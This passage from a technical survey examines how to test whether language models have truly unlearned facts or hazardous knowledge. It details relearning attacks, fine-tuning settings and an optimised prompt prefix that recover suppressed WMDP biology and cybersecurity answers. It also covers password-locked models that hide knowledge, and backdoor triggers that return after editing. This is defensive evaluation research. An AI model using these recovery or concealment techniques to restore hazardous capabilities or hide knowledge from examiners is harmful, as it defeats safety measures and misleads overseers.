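They fine-tuned only the first half of the layers on the random birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, using other people's birthdays as the retain set. The information had to still be there, since the layers that stored it were unchanged, and the model had to tell the two groups of people apart. After unlearning, it scored 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the forget set back to 83%.

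The two experiments provide reference points for the test: 31.2% for a model that never had the facts, and 83% for a model that was certainly suppressing them. But the suppression was artificial, with a clean boundary between the layers that stored the facts and those that suppressed them. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result applies to more natural cases.

They also acknowledge that a failed recovery does not prove removal. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not recover V. The test might also miss knowledge that the model reveals only when given a password. The outcome also depends on how hard the attacker tries. RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, failed to do so once they searched more widely for suitable training settings.

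The test does not work for abilities, because someone who practises half of a set of programming problems gets better at the other half. A recovered score would therefore not show that the ability had been there before. Even for facts, achieving low overlap seems to require discarding many questions, since WMDP was filtered down to a quarter of its questions. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not require removal, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak with the information still in its weights. They prefer removal as a target because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and easy to overestimate.

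### Does retraining uncover facts or teach them?

The test depends on T teaching nothing about V. Feng and colleagues showed that this assumption can easily fail. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 *TOFU* authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before *TOFU* existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about authors it had never seen, presumably because it had picked up patterns in how GPT-4 invents people or writes wrong options.

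Real questions have such patterns too. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at the cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised accuracy. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 questions, compared with 14% of the other seven. One question was about the purpose of a "max_len" flag. The right answer was that it sets a maximum length, which a model can guess from the name without having kept any of the unlearned knowledge.

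These findings weaken the WMDP results more than the *Years* results, because every option in *Years* is a year and a model can't use length to guess the answer. Ruling out guessing requires a control model that never saw the facts, which is easy to arrange for invented birthdays but very hard for knowledge from pre-training. Researchers therefore cannot check the independence of the facts that matter most in practice and have to argue for it instead.

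Some later studies relax the condition further. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the removal of whole concepts, such as Harry Potter, by retraining on T. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains on paragraphs about each of 18 concepts, leaving out direct answers to the test questions, and treats any recovery as evidence of suppression. This inference is unreliable because a paragraph can leave out an answer and still make it easy to work out, as the earlier examples of family relationships show.

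Feng and colleagues also object that the result depends on how one scores a multiple-choice question. On WMDP's biology questions, fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when they took the most probable letter as the model's answer, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly after NPO. This disagreement matters for predicting how a model will behave in use, but it matters less for the mutual-information criterion. If the model picks the correct letter more often than guessing and T can explain, the information has to come from the weights, even if another scoring method doesn't detect it.

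Feng and colleagues apply similar accounting to prompts. Łucki and colleagues found a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. Specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and a prefix of that length can hold about 1,500, so Feng and colleagues warn that the answers might be coming from the prompt itself. But the search for the prefix used fewer than ten questions, so there is no obvious way hundreds of other answers could have got into it.

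### Methods that hold up better

None of the methods in the original experiments removed facts from pre-training. Newer ones come much closer.

Sondej and Yang attribute the recovery of unlearned facts to the damage that unlearning does to knowledge many facts share. The weight changes they computed for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. A model can become worse at naming Paris because unlearning has damaged its knowledge of what a capital is, and retraining on other capitals would repair that. In 50 runs on cybersecurity questions, unlearning that occurred before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% survived retraining, while later unlearning was usually reversible. They think this explains the near-total recovery that Deeb and Roger saw with a 5% limit, though that limit was on accuracy, not loss, so the two figures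 are not directly comparable.

The CIR method finds the directions in activations and gradients that are common across the training texts and removes them before computing each change to the weights. The remaining activations and gradients are mostly specific to the fact.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, adopt zero mutual information as the ideal and examine why retraining restores unlearned knowledge so well. They split a model's activations into directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Existing methods mostly changed the few dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the many minor directions withstood retraining much better. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss.

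The table shows their results on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is the average probability, in per cent, that the model assigns to the right option. "MLP breaking" is a loss from Sondej and Yang that pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values.

| Method | *Years*, unlearned | *Years*, retrained on T | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained on T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
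| None (original model) | 68.4 | – | 57.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 | 64.0 | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The first methods in the table reproduce the old result on a slightly newer model. With the last one, the attacker scores about 31% on both datasets, close to the score of the control model that had never seen the birthdays. The score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 65.1 to 63.8 after unlearning *Years* and to 64.7 after unlearning cybersecurity. An older technique called SAM, added to MLP breaking and CIR in place of MCU, lowered the attacker's cybersecurity score a little further, to 28.5%, but small differences between the best methods mean little because V has only about 40 cybersecurity questions.

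Whether these facts are gone is harder to say. The explanation that Xiao and colleagues give concerns how fast retraining reverses a change. In their simplified model, the share of a change that an attacker reverses along one direction after t steps is about

1 − exp(−cσ²t)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. A small σ² makes the reversal slow. A method could therefore pass the test by putting its changes where retraining rarely reaches, whether or not someone could still work the answers out from the weights. They argue that more steps would not help either, because along minor directions the training signals from different examples cancel out. That also concerns only attacks that train on related data.

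In a stronger attack, the attacker also has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations on T. After gradient ascent, this attack brought accuracy on V back to 58.6% for cybersecurity and 64.7% for biology, slightly above the original model. After MLP breaking with CIR and MCU, it reached only 28.7% and 28.0%. An attacker who already had the original model would not need this attack, but it is a demanding test of what the weights still hold. The low accuracy after MLP breaking makes simple suppression a less likely explanation for these results than for those of any earlier method.

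## What it costs an attacker to recover the knowledge

Under the mutual-information criterion, an attacker has unlimited time to study the weights. Real attackers have limited time, data and computing power, and the third criterion is based on how much of these they would need to recover the knowledge. Knowledge counts as removed if recovering it from the unlearned model takes at least as much as teaching it to the retrained reference, which never had it.

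Let C(M) be the lowest cost at which an attack of an agreed kind brings a model M up to an agreed score on the forget set. With U as the unlearned model and A(D \ S) as the retrained reference, the criterion is

C(U) ≥ C(A(D \ S))

An unlearning method passes automatically if its models have the same distribution of weights as the reference, because every attack then takes the same effort on average. Other models can come close. The student that Lee and colleagues trained from random weights relearned Korean at almost the same pace as the reference.

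### Relearning time

The idea goes back to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), which studied small image classifiers. One network recognised the faces of ten celebrities, and the paper tested several ways of making it forget one of them. The crudest method deletes the part of the final layer that computes that person's score. The network then misclassifies all of the person's photographs, just as a network retrained without them does, though every earlier layer is intact. Gradient ascent also produced an error of 100%.

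Golatkar and colleagues looked beyond the error rate by training the networks on the forgotten photographs again and counting the epochs (full passes through the data) until the loss fell to a fixed threshold. After gradient ascent or training on random labels, the networks relearned very quickly. Their own two methods, which add noise to the weights, slowed relearning and brought it closer to the pace of a network that had never seen the photographs. The noise also raised the error on test images to about 21%, compared with 18.4% for the retrained network.

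They describe the ideal relearning time simply as slow. Chundawat and colleagues later made the comparison with a retrained model explicit in the Anamnesis Index, which *CovarNav* (2023) defines as

AIN = relearning time of the unlearned model / relearning time of the retrained reference

Relearning time here means the time until accuracy on the forget set is within a chosen margin of the original model's. An index near 1 is ideal, and one far below 1 suggests that information remains. *CovarNav* also treats an index far above 1 as a fault, because it suggests that the weights changed so drastically that they reveal that unlearning took place. A criterion that only requires relearning to be difficult would pass such a model even if it no longer worked. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), rates relearning time as easy to understand but weak as an evaluation.

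### Fifty steps or five hundred

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forget set covers 200 people like Marta Ellinwood, and an attacker wants a model to choose the right birth year for 80% of them. Unlearned model C reaches that level after 50 steps of fine-tuning, and unlearned model D after 500. This difference alone does not show that unlearning suppressed the years in C but removed them from D.

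| | Steps needed | Ratio if the reference needs 520 steps | Ratio if the reference needs 55 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model C | 50 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Model D | 500 | 0.96 | 9.1 |

If the reference needs 520 steps, the conclusion is right. But short facts are easy to teach, and with a higher learning rate the reference might need only 55. Model C then relearns about as fast as a model that never knew the years, and the small difference could be chance, since the number of steps also varies between references trained with different random seeds. Fifty steps can therefore mean either that the knowledge was hidden or that it was absent. Model D takes nine times as long as the reference, probably because unlearning damaged it so badly that fine-tuning has to repair it first.

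### What goes into the cost

Steps are only a rough measure of effort. If the batches are the same size, 50 steps on a model with 70 billion parameters take about seven times as much computation as 500 steps on a model with one billion. Computing power is hardly an obstacle for models as small as those in most unlearning papers. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its shortest relearning attack took about 30 minutes on a model with one billion parameters and over an hour on one with 14 billion.

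Access to the model matters more than the resources an attack requires. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that an attacker may still be able to fine-tune a model with private weights through a paid service. Someone who can only send prompts can't use a relearning attack.

The attacker also needs examples to train on, but an attacker who already has the whole forget set doesn't need the model. Hu and colleagues therefore use "relearning" only for fine-tuning on data that does not contain the answers, and call the rest plain learning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model unlearn ten fictional authors from *TOFU*. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of these authors' books and asked for a title that the questions never mentioned. The attack recovered such titles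 more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

The success rate fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning, regardless of how much unlearning came before. An experimenter who knows the titles can see when the success rate peaks, but a real attacker would have to guess which of many fine-tuned versions was most accurate. Papers usually report the effort needed for the best run and leave out the search for it, so they understate the effort required of an attacker who doesn't have the answers.

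Training on the forget set itself is still informative if the reference model gets the same training. If the unlearned model then learns much faster than the reference, it probably retained some of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger avoid teaching the answers by retraining on independent facts.

### How the attack's settings change the result

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported how an attacker's choice of learning rate, optimizer, training data and number of epochs affects the outcome of the attack. They used a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 20 of the 200 *TOFU* authors, and ran every attack on a retrained reference too. One of their unlearning methods was their own, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which zeroes a small share of the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

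They measure recovery by *extraction strength*. A tester supplies the beginning of an answer and lets the model continue. If k is the length of the shortest beginning from which the model completes the rest exactly, and n is the length of the whole answer, then

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

A model that needs the first 40% of an answer scores 0.6, and one that needs none of it scores 1. All the attacks in the table train on the forget and retain sets together. AdamW, Adagrad and SGD are optimizers, which are rules for using gradients to update the weights.

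| Attack | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| SGD, 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Adagrad, 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
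| AdamW, 0.00001, ten epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

A tester who had tried only SGD would have scored RMU below the reference and concluded that the knowledge about the authors was gone. Doubling AdamW's learning rate from its lowest setting raised RMU's score almost tenfold, while the reference barely moved. At the highest learning rate, the four models look alike again because the attack damaged all of them. An attack can therefore miss remaining knowledge if it is too weak or if it damages the model too much. Chen and colleagues discard settings in which no unlearned model recovers much, reasoning that such an attack cannot be used to judge robustness.

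After ten epochs, every unlearned model had recovered most of the answers, which the paper describes as the knowledge coming back. Part of this recovery must be new learning, since the attack data contained the answers and the reference model also rose to 0.365. The number of epochs needed to reach a given score is a more useful measure. To reach 0.3, the reference needed between five and ten epochs, FRP and NPO between three and five, and RMU less than one. By linear interpolation, FRP needed roughly 0.54 times as many epochs as the reference, NPO 0.42 times and RMU at most 0.12 times. To reach 0.1, the reference needed just over three epochs and the others at most one, so every ratio is about 0.3 or less. None of the three methods meets the criterion, and how far they fall short depends on the target score.

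FRP also lowered the model's score on everything else from about 0.59, the reference's level, to 0.41, whereas RMU kept it at 0.58. In a separate comparison of models with similar scores on other material, FRP still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than RMU, so this damage does not fully explain FRP's better result.

Recovery also depended on the choice of data. One epoch on the retain set alone left RMU at 0.039, and one epoch on the forget set alone left it at 0.038, but one epoch on both raised it to 0.461. The forget set is only a tenth of the combined data, so training on it alone also meant far fewer steps, and the experiment does not show whether the data or the number of steps made the difference. In the paper's main experiments, a different RMU model recovered from training on the retain set alone, rising from 0.056 to 0.291. Two models unlearned by the same method can differ a great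 deal in how easily an attacker can recover the knowledge.

Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why it matters which data the attacker has. In a simple layer, fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its input activation. If that activation is near zero on the retain set, training on the retain set hardly changes the weight, and an edit made there survives. If the attacker also trains on examples from the forget set, the activation returns and the weight can change. Editing such weights therefore makes recovery harder for attackers who lack the forget set, but does much less against those who have it.

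### When little comes back

A tester can fix the relearning budget and measure how much accuracy returns, instead of fixing a target and measuring how much relearning it takes to reach it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Peter Triantafillou gave the same relearning budget to versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge with eleven different methods. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant of RMU regained 30.

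Six of the eleven models regained almost nothing, at most 1.2 points, but none is an example of successful removal. Three had hardly changed during unlearning, so they still had the knowledge and had nothing to regain. The other three, including the gradient ascent and gradient difference models, had collapsed. Their predictions on ordinary text had become hundreds or thousands of times worse by a standard measure, and the budget was too small to repair them.

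TRIAGE separates these cases by measuring how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight before and after unlearning. On ordinary text, this sensitivity changed by 11% to 15% in the collapsed models and by at most about 2% in the others. An ordinary test of general ability would also have exposed the collapse. Recovery ranged from 6 to 30 points among the five models that had changed without collapsing. One of them had lost only 9% of its original accuracy on the hazardous questions, so it had little to regain.

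Llama 3.1 has no counterpart trained without the hazardous material, so these figures cannot be turned into cost ratios. Some of the regained accuracy may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. Still, the size of the difference between RMU and a collapsed model is a good reason to report resistance to relearning only alongside a measure of the model's other capabilities.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

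Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting in two ways. It is *reversible* if a short relearning phase brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to the original level, and *irreversible* if accuracy stays well below that level. Either kind is *catastrophic* if accuracy on the retain set collapses too. Relearning may use no more data than the forget set contains.

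Their clearest case is Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. They used gradient ascent to make it unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over a series of 100 requests, and accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. Five example answers in the prompt, reworded prompts and a jailbreak recovered at most 0.03%. Rounding the weights to four bits each, which can undo very small edits, recovered nothing. Relearning restored accuracy to 78.2%.

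Catastrophic forgetting had left the model unable to follow jailbreaks or ordinary questions. A tester using only prompts would have found no trace of the knowledge, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

In another test, Xu and colleagues varied the relearning data. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forget set after relearning from zero.

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
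| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The unrelated text did not contain the abstracts or the code, so most of the 65.7% must come from something that survived in the weights. It is less clear what survived, because abstracts and code are partly predictable, and a model that had never seen these documents would presumably score much better than zero on them. Relearning may have restored a general ability to read and write, along with an unknown amount of the unlearned content. Putting a retrained reference model through the same procedure would have helped to separate the two.

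The definition of reversibility has the same gap. A retrained reference that learned the forget set within the budget would count as a case of reversible forgetting, although it had no earlier knowledge to recover.

Irreversible forgetting was easy to produce by destroying the model. With a learning rate five times higher, relearning on the whole forget set brought accuracy to only 2.1% on the forget set and 1.8% on the retain set. Xu and colleagues also report one "seemingly irreversible" case in which the model was not destroyed, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8% and rose to only 46.9% after relearning on part of the retain set. In a second run with unrelated text, it rose from 27.8% to 31.5%.

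"Seemingly" is the right word because this test used none of the forget set, while a tenth of it was enough to restore performance in the main experiments. The two models had also lost 9.6 and 14.1 points on the retain set, which is a lot for forgetting that is supposed to be targeted. The case shows that some attackers would fail, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attacker with a few of the original documents would need.

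### Locked knowledge and cheap facts

A fact that a model still holds is usually quick to recover, but it can be present and still hard to extract. Roger imagines a method that makes a model forget hazardous information on most prompts but recall it when the prompt contains a password. If this behavior also withstood fine-tuning, an attacker without the password could not extract the information even with full access to the weights. The information would count as removed if removal were judged by the effort needed to recover it, yet anyone with the password could show that it was still there.

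A hypothetical example shows how large the gap could be between what a model's weights contain and what an attacker can extract. Suppose a password-locked model holds the birth years of 1,000 people. Each year is equally likely to be one of four, so the full list carries 2,000 bits of information. The password is 40 random digits, or about 133 bits. Because the password would reveal every year, someone with the weights has at most about 133 bits of uncertainty about the list. The weights therefore contain at least about 2,000 − 133 = 1,867 bits of information about the years. But if the attacker can only guess passwords, there are 10⁴⁰ possibilities, and looking the people up would be far easier.

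No existing unlearning method is known to hide knowledge the way encryption does. In the password-locked model that Dingeto tested, the right answers could still be read from the activations. Roger doubts that any model can resist fine-tuning by an attacker with full access and decent resources. If he is right, a failed relearning attack suggests that the knowledge was removed, because hiding it from fine-tuning is nearly impossible. If developers learn to build locks that resist fine-tuning, a failed attack could mean that the knowledge was either removed or hidden, and Roger would then suspect that it was still there even in models without a password.

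The opposite case is more common. A retrained reference model does not contain Ellinwood's birth year, but an attacker who finds it in a public register can train the model on it in a few steps or simply put it in the prompt. Making the model answer 1957 takes almost no effort, so anyone who judged by effort alone would conclude that the year had been in the model all along. Comparing the unlearned model with the reference corrects this mistake, but the comparison is too coarse to be useful when one model needs two steps and the other needs three.

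Even a ratio well below 1 doesn't prove that the unlearned model still contains the fact. The model might have lost every birth year but still recognise the people's names, which the reference model has never been trained on. The unlearned model could then learn the years faster without having kept any of them.

### Is cost a good enough standard?

The best argument for using cost is that the alternative, an information-based definition, is unworkable. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their definition of this kind assumes an attacker who knows the entire training procedure and can, for example, simulate every possible training run. They suggested studying a realistic set of attacks instead. Cost is also close to what matters for hazardous knowledge, because a developer wants to know whether the model makes an attacker's work easier than a model that never learned the material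 would, and a cost ratio addresses that directly.

The main objection is that the answer changes whenever someone invents a better attack. As with the mutual-information criterion, failed attacks never prove that a model passes. Comparing with a reference model helps a little, but not enough. A more efficient way of fine-tuning may reduce the training both models need, but in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, doubling the lowest learning rate greatly changed the result for RMU and left the reference almost unchanged.

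The criterion can still be useful, since engineers accept standards of the same kind for locks and encryption. But a claim of removal based on the effort needed for recovery covers only particular attacks at a particular date. That may be acceptable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict fine-tuning or replace the model when an easier attack appears. It is a much weaker assurance for a model with public weights, because nobody can recall the copies and a later attack will work on all of them. It is weaker still for someone like Ellinwood, who asked for her birth year to be deleted and has little use for a promise that it is currently hard to find.

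## Absence from the model's internal representations

A developer who wants to offer Ellinwood more than a promise about current attacks can examine the model's activations. Under the fourth criterion, her birth year is gone if no layer's activations carry it in a form that an examiner can read or a model can use. The examiner trains a probe on the activations to test whether the year is readable, then moves the activations into another model and checks whether it produces the right answer to test whether the year is usable. The year can be readable without being usable, for example if a layer holds a copy that no later layer draws on.

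### An output layer that ignores the answer

The September 2026 paper by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, which has the same title as Wei and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proves that a model's last activations can still contain a fact when its output reveals nothing about it. A model with only two activations is enough to show how this can happen.

Suppose again that a coin toss decided whether the document gave Ellinwood's birth year as 1957 or 1958. When someone asks for the year, the first activation, a, is always 1. The second, s, is 1 if the document said 1957 and −1 if it said 1958. The output layer computes

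score of 1957 = a + 3s

score of 1958 = a − 3s

If the document said 1957, the scores are 4 and −2, and the model gives 1957 a probability of 0.998. An unlearning method then changes one weight from −3 to 3, so both scores equal a + 3s and each year gets a probability of 0.5 whatever the document said. The output now contains 0 bits of information about the coin toss, but s still contains the full bit.

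The output layer still responds to s, but it moves both scores together, which has no effect on the probabilities. The theorem also covers approximate cases. If a step of length 1 along some direction changes every score by the same amount, give or take ε, the output reveals at most

ε² · Var(μ)

nats, where μ is the average signal along that direction for a given answer and a nat is 1.44 bits. With weights of 3.1 and 2.9 on s, ε would be 0.1 and the limit 0.014 bits. The actual figure is 0.007 bits, because the model would favour the right year by only 55% to 45%.

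For the activations, the theorem gives a lower bound of ½ log(1 + N/τ²), where τ² is the variance of the noise along the direction and N measures how widely a continuous signal spreads. For a coin toss, N is zero and the bound is also zero, so the bit in the example has to be counted directly.

A more serious weakness is that the limit for the output holds the prompt fixed, while the limit for the activations does not. If the forget set covers many people, anyone who has the list of people and years can work out the year from activations that only identify the person. In that sense, even the retrained reference "contains" the years. The theorem shows that an output layer can hide a fact, but not that unlearning methods work this way.

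In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) extend the point to every test of outputs. For any model, they construct another with identical outputs that also computes all of the original model's features and connects them to the output with weights of zero. A probe would detect all of these features, although the model doesn't use them.

### Probes that write out the answer

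To see what real methods leave behind, Reisizadeh and colleagues attached a new output layer to each layer of several unlearned models. They started each new layer as a copy of the model's own output layer, trained it on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and tested it on the other 20%. This *generative probe* writes its answer token by token instead of choosing among options.

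They used 400 questions about *TOFU* authors, news articles and questions from the MUSE benchmark, and biology questions from WMDP with the answer options removed. On all three, the probes recovered material that most unlearned models no longer output. One MUSE question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the last produced the correct year, 2005.

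The generative probe recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model, even though the RMU model had lower accuracy on the original multiple-choice biology questions and linear probes had found little in its layers. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that a multiple-choice probe fails as soon as unlearning disturbs the ranking of a few options at one position, whereas a written answer can draw on information at many positions.

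The generative probe is also a linear map at each step, so linearity does not explain the difference. But the probe has as many weights as Llama 2 7B's output layer, about 131 million (32,000 × 4,096), so it can learn a good deal from a few hundred answers.

The paper reports probes only on the original and unlearned models, not on a model never trained on the data, although *TOFU* makes it possible to produce such a model with little compute. If the split was random, the probe was trained on about 16 of the 20 questions about each author and could have learned names and themes that recur in the other four. Without a control model of this kind, nobody can tell how much of the recovered text came from the unlearned model and how much from the probe's training.

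### What a probe finds in a model that never saw the data

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran this control on image classifiers. They made networks unlearn a class of pictures, such as airplanes, then trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations for pictures from every class, including the unlearned one. The table shows percentage accuracy on the unlearned class for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures with ten and a hundred classes. NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference, and SCRUB trains a network to diverge from the original on the forget set and imitate it elsewhere.

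| Model | CIFAR-10, own answers | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, own answers | CIFAR-100, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 0.2 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 67.2 |

The retrained network was trained without the class, yet the probe identified the class most of the time, and on CIFAR-100 the probe did better on this network than on the original. Features that a network learns from birds and trucks also help separate airplanes from other things, and the probe learns the label from its own training pictures. A high probe score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of the class survived. In this table, only random labels on CIFAR-10 scored clearly above the retrained network.

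Gao and colleagues treat the features in the retrained network as something a better method should remove. During unlearning, they tie each class's output weights to the average activations for that class. Combined with the existing method UNSIR, this lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31%, but the network's own accuracy on the unlearned class rose from 0.5% to 13%. That trade may be reasonable if the goal is to remove the ability to distinguish airplanes from other classes, but it goes too far if the goal is only to remove the influence of the airplane pictures.

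Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned network's probe score with the scores of networks retrained without the data, rather than with zero. They train several of these networks using different random seeds and measure how far the unlearned network's score lies from their average at each layer. A score far above the retrained networks' range suggests hidden knowledge, while one far below it means that the method erased more than retraining would have, which an observer can also detect.

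Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used ten retrained networks in a similar way. They compared activations with a measure that equals 1 when two networks arrange the same pictures in the same way. On the unlearned class, the average similarity to the ten networks was 0.800 for another retrained network, 0.580 for the original network and 0.517 for the network unlearned with SCRUB. The SCRUB network classified no pictures of the class correctly, but its activations were further from the retrained networks' than the original network's were. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found a similar drift in language models. Their activations moved away from the fine-tuned model's but did not return to those of the model before fine-tuning.

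However, a network's distance from the retrained networks does not show that it kept the knowledge. UNSIR's similarity was only 0.017, but it had badly damaged the network, whose accuracy on the other classes fell to 28%. Yong and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a pass, because a result in the normal range means only that no problem appeared on this measure.

A backdoor experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. An attacker had poisoned some training images so that a trigger made the network give the attacker's label. Editing one layer, with only a tenth of the poisoned images known, reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Probes still found the trigger in earlier layers, and the attack returned after one to ten training steps. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored the attack.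 The same step left the attack's success rate near zero in a network never trained on poisoned images, which rules out the explanation that the eight images taught the trigger from scratch.

Another solution is to train the probe on data that cannot teach it the answer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with artificial text generated by rules, some of which are missing from the fine-tuning data. The probe is trained to read a symbol from activations on text that uses only the kept rules, then tested on text that uses a deleted rule for the same symbol. It can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rule in the same way as the others. For facts, one could train the probe on some people's random birth years and test it on other people's, much as Deeb and Roger did with retraining. This works for independent facts, but not for a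 class of pictures, because the probe's training and test examples then share the same answer.

### Training a model against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned their probe into an unlearning method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). While probes at four layers learn to recover the forget set, the model learns to make them fail. It minimises

L_f + α · L_r − β · L_p

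where L_f is the NPO loss on the forget set, L_r the ordinary loss on the retain set and L_p the average loss of the best probes. The minus sign rewards activations from which even a well-trained probe predicts badly.

The gains from PARS were modest. On TOFU, the share of forget-set answers that matched the truth was 26.7% in the original model, 18.6% after NPO and 13.0% after PARS. A short relearning attack raised both unlearned models to 20.4%. On MUSE, PARS resisted relearning better. Its score for reproducing articles word for word rose to 26.8, compared with 41.3 for a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, and its question-answering score rose to 45.3, compared with 50.1. Those scores are about 35% and 10% lower, but the paper's text reports reductions of 61% and 19%, which its table does not support.

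One result suggests that PARS overshoots. On a membership test where a lower score means the forget set looks less like data the model was trained on, the original model scored −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. The paper counts this as a success, but a model never trained on text about these authors would hardly assign their biographies such low probabilities, so an observer could probably tell that the model had been made to unlearn them.

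PARS also trains against the same kind of probe that found remaining knowledge after the other methods, and a different kind might still detect knowledge that this one misses. Dingeto's model learned to defeat a readout but kept its abilities, so a defeated probe should not be taken as proof of removal.

### Letting the original model read the activations

Lee, Kim and Jo's Unlearning Depth Score, from May 2026, uses the original model instead of a trained probe to read the unlearned model's internal representations. The original model encodes the fact, so it can use any trace of it.

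The examiner runs the sentence "Marta Ellinwood was born in 1957" through the original model, the retrained reference and the unlearned model, and records the log probability that the original gives to 1957. In the first stage, the examiner replaces one layer's activations in the original model with the reference's, at the position that predicts the year, and lets the remaining layers run. The resulting fall in log probability, D_ref, measures how much information that layer carries that the reference lacks. The examiner repeats this for every layer and ignores those where the fall is 0.05 or less.

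The second stage does the same with the unlearned model's activations and gives D_unl. If they still carry the year, the original model can use it and the probability barely falls. If the year is gone, the probability falls as far as it did with the reference. Two formulas turn this into a score:

ratio at a layer = D_unl / D_ref, limited to between 0 and 1

score for the fact = Σ (D_ref · ratio) / Σ D_ref

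The sums run over the layers that passed the first stage. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is gone to the same extent as in the reference. The model's score is the average over all facts.

The original model contains the answer, so its later layers might retrieve it again from the words of the question. The first stage accounts for this, because the reference's activations would then cause no fall either and the layer would be excluded. But the examiner replaces activations only where the model predicts the answer. The score could therefore miss knowledge that remains at the position of Ellinwood's name and never reaches the end of the sentence.

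One example shows why it matters which model is used to read the internal representations. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" had supposedly unlearned that an author wrote "historical fiction". The table compares the score's ratios with those from the logit lens, using the original model's output step for the lens.

| Layer | D_ref | D_unl | Ratio | Ratio from the logit lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
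| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

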